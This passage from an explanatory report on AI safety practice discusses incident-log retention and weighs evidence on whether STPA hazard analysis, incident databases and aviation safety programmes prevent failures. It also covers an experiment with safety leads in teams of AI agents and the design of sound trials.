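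Companies have reasons to keep few records. Storage costs money, customers ask for confidentiality, and a detailed log may become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

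If logs are kept only briefly, they can be deleted before the legal reporting period starts. The AI Act's 15 days run from when a provider learns of an incident, while a 30-day retention period runs from the conversation. If the injured customer's lawyer writes to the pharmacy chain ten weeks after the conversation, the chain can still report on time but will have no log to analyse. An AI Office order to preserve data would also come too late.

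Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs investigation. The initial period would be longer where harm is more likely or more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Public reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could request the rest. Companies and regulators would need a secure way to share this material, and none existed when the paper appeared in 2025.

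## Whether either method has been shown to prevent failures

Keeping detailed records costs companies money and reduces customers' privacy, which supporters of both methods justify by the failures they expect to prevent. Prevention is hard to demonstrate because an analyst has to estimate how many failures there would have been without the method, and some ways of estimating this are much more reliable than others.

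| Type of evidence | Example from the pharmacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement after the event | The investigator concludes that a hazard analysis would have caught the faulty update | She already knows what went wrong |
| Comparison of hazards found | Two teams study the same chatbot with different methods | A longer list of hazards may not lead to fewer injuries |
| Comparison of rates before and after | The chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers in the year after the investigation | Something else may have changed, or the earlier year may have been unlucky |
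| Controlled experiment | A lottery decides which of several pharmacy chains adopt the method | Severe harm may be too rare to measure |

### Google's use of STPA

The most quoted evidence for STPA in software is a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites Google's conclusion that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if the engineers had done it at the start. That conclusion comes from a 2021 account by Falzone of Google and John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*.

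People with an interest in the method made this judgement in hindsight, and the pilot had no comparison group. Two engineers might have found some of the same defects by spending five months rereading old incident reports.

*The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software reliability, criticises estimates of the share of past outages a tool would have prevented. Managers who hear a figure of 20% tend to expect about 20% fewer outages in future. The post recommends treating reliability work as improving a system's odds of staying up, without assuming a fixed effect.

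Falzone and his colleague Treynor Sloss described Google's later work in a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. Their main example is a program that reduces a service's reserved computing resources when the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new limit below what the service needed. Google's engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a wrong reduction, but the system sent no notice that a reduction was pending. The limit took effect and caused a significant outage.

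Both weaknesses were in the feedback, which STPA examines. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google's engineers had paid much more attention to the commands. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss were writing after the outage, so the example shows that STPA can explain the outage but not that it would have prevented it.

They also report that Google has found hundreds of dangerous scenarios, with a few weeks of engineering work per analysis, and fixed them before they caused outages. How many outages this prevented depends on how likely each scenario was. Fixing 200 scenarios prevents about two outages a year if each had a 1% chance of happening in a year, but only one every 50 years if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Klein, in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that a Google team prevented major incidents by using STPA during design. To test these claims, Google would have to compare outage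 rates for similar teams with and without STPA.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Teikari, who reviewed hazard-analysis methods for the Finnish research institute VTT in 2014, also reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that the older methods had missed.

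Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested part of this claim by asking 21 students to analyse three systems, including a train-door controller and anti-lock brakes. They used STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer. The result supports the claim about hazards better than the claim about cost, although experienced analysts might work faster.

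The best evidence from industry concerns an aircraft engine. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed the standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis found a potentially catastrophic failure that the earlier work had missed, and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. People with standard STPA training later analysed the same system and consistently found the flaws.

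Meanwhile, regulators approved other aircraft whose engine controls had the same intended functions, without an STPA analysis. Twice, both engines of such an aircraft shut down unexpectedly. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the shutdowns happened exactly as the analysis had predicted years before, and that the changes made after the second one matched those it had recommended.

This case is much stronger than Google's pilot because the prediction came before the event, so hindsight cannot explain it. It still doesn't show how often such predictions come true. An analysis that lists 31 problems has more chances to be right than one that lists three, and the case became well known because two shutdowns followed. Thomas also has an interest in the result as a co-author of the handbook.

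The same evaluation, sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, included a more systematic test. Specialists from the agency, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems, then compared their findings with those of the standard methods and with safety events that neither group of analysts had known about. The design is good, but the published results are mainly the specialists' opinions, not counts of the flaws each method found and missed. Most of them thought STPA would have caught the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but they said so after the accidents.

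For AI, the usual alternative to STPA is less formal than a fault tree. Mylius found that developers of the most advanced models described workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. He used STPA to identify causes missing from an existing safety argument for an AI system, but the argument's writers had not meant it to be exhaustive. He also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

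A fair comparison would need several teams for each method, since analysts using the same method often disagree. It would also need counts of false alarms and hours of work. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that an STPA team usually needs an experienced facilitator, so an AI developer without one might get worse results than Rolls-Royce did.

### Repeated failures and missing responses

McGregor hoped that the AI Incident Database would prevent repeat failures, but it contains many similar ones. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 incidents and found 41 Tesla crashes, several involving emergency vehicles, and 44 attempted or successful scams, almost all using deepfakes. Another seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings.

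These repeats do not show that the database has failed, because people may be using such systems more, and the database does not record the mistakes that developers avoid after reading it. Scams are also a poor test, because scammers want to repeat what worked. Richards and colleagues cite one measured benefit, from an undergraduate machine learning course that used the database. It improved students' understanding of AI harms and made those harms seem more urgent, but this does not show that the database prevents failures.

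The database's editors hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, and since 2023 they have marked reports that contain a company's response. By March 2025 they had marked 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or a remark a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered, and in these the companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned or would change.

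Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and run the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. Incidents with an unknown developer and deployer made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the developer or deployer. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the editors marked 21 reports of reactions from parents, officials and others. Incidents in which a business had deployed another company's language model drew no responses.

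Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond better when their systems harm organisations than when they harm individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Such patterns could easily change as the database grows, because they rest on only 48 incidents, which were marked inconsistently.

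Even a substantial response may have little to do with the database. Detroit's police changed their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The database recorded the change, but the lawsuit more likely caused it.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The best-known attempt to prevent accidents by combining causal analysis with accident rates is in aviation. After two airliner crashes killed 340 people in the United States in 1996, a presidential commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate fivefold within ten years. The government, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team.

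The team's analysts studied past accidents, identified what had contributed to them, and proposed changes to equipment, training and procedures. They scored each change by how much it would have reduced the chance of each past accident. The team chose changes with a large expected benefit that airlines could realistically make, then tracked the risk.

According to the Federal Aviation Administration, the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This measure weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, then divides the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills half the people on board therefore counts half as much as one that kills everyone, whatever the size of the aircraft.

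The 83% is a change over time, not an estimate of the team's effect. The Federal Aviation Administration credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team. One of the team's measures was to equip aircraft with systems that give better warning of high ground. But some airlines had started to install these systems after the Cali crash, and the government later made them compulsory. To estimate its contribution, the team would need to know how quickly airlines would have installed them without the team.

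The scores cannot show whether the method prevents failures, because they are judgements about accidents whose causes the analysts already knew. But the team did state which accidents each change should prevent, which most organisations don't do. If a high-ground warning works, for example, crashes into mountains should decrease more than other crashes. An analyst can check this, although with few crashes the check is weak.

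### Regression to the mean

Organisations often start a safety programme after an unusually bad period. Their failure rate is then likely to fall even if the programme does nothing, because the bad period was partly due to chance. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use AI to sort patients' messages, and each clinic's system makes an average of two dangerous errors a year. The clinics are equally safe, so their error counts differ only by chance. In any one year, about 53 clinics will have five or more errors, averaging 5.4 each. If investigators visit those 53, their average will probably fall by 63% the next year, back to about two, even if the investigators' recommendations have no effect. Real clinics differ in safety, so the fall would be smaller.

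The crashes of 1996 create the same problem for aviation, because a comparison starting that year would make almost any later programme look successful. Averaging the rate over many earlier years reduces this error but also includes older aircraft and procedures, which makes it harder to separate the programme's effect from general progress. The safest solution is to select the worst clinics or airlines and randomly choose which receive the programme first. Regression to the mean would then affect both groups equally.

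### An experiment with a safety lead

Researchers have come closer to this design with teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed how a team divided its responsibilities, which in STAMP's terms is a change to the control structure. The experiments on the health-care algorithm, by contrast, changed what a model predicted.

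In the main task, agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even perfect software would have had to treat 27 patients to catch 95% of cases, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

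An ordinary team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. In one arrangement, the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work.

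| Arrangement | Average gain over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 percentage points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |

The safety lead's gain amounts to about seven of the 28 patients with sepsis. A safety lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and combining it with the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. These programmers were also told to fix any problem they saw, so the safety lead probably helped because the job belonged to one agent.

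Srinivasan and colleagues examined the agents' records to explain the gain. They found that agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it missed patients and try to repair it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the safety lead's advantage fell from 26.4 points to 6.4. This explanation is less certain than the gain because the researchers did not assign the behaviours. They also identified the behaviours using a language model that had access to each run's outcome. The model had to support its labels with quotations, but the outcomes could still have influenced them.

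The combined arrangement also did best when agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although for one model it closed only part of the gap between teams and a single agent. In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals, and an independent ethics lead helped teams using the model that had the clearest gap.

This experiment is direct evidence that a change in control structure can reduce unsafe results. However, it used simulations with only one company's models. The sepsis score also counts missed cases but not unnecessary treatment, so a hospital could not assume the safer software was better overall. The researchers took the idea of diffused responsibility from studies of human groups, so the experiment supports Leveson's view of why systems fail more than it supports STPA or CAST as ways to find the right repair.

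### What a sound trial would need

Researchers could test hazard-finding methods fairly cheaply by planting known faults in copies of an AI system. They would randomly assign teams to STPA, fault trees or an unstructured review, and count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Such a trial would show which method finds more faults, but only of the kinds the researchers thought to plant.

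A trial to test whether either method prevents failures would have to follow real organisations. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to four groups that receive causal investigations, regular reports of their failure rates, both, or neither. Clinics that share a supplier should be in the same group, because a repair for one may reach the others. The researchers would also need to record which recommendations each clinic carried out, because even a good diagnosis cannot prevent failures unless someone acts on it.

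Outsiders should look for failures in the same way at every clinic, for example by checking a random sample of messages. If the trial relied on the clinics' own reports, clinics with investigators might notice and report more failures, which could make a useful method appear harmful.

The size of the trial depends on how many failures occur. If two groups have equal exposure, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a method that halves the failure rate requires about 50 failures in the comparison group and 25 in the other. A method that reduces the rate by 30% requires about 150 and 105. At two errors per clinic per year, 75 comparison clinics could record 150 errors in a year, although faults shared between clinics would increase the number required.

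Severe failures are much harder to study this way. Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes in 271 million miles. At that rate, a comparison group would have to drive about 4.5 billion miles to record 50. A trial could more realistically count precursors, such as cars entering closed lanes, and use a causal model to estimate the deaths prevented.
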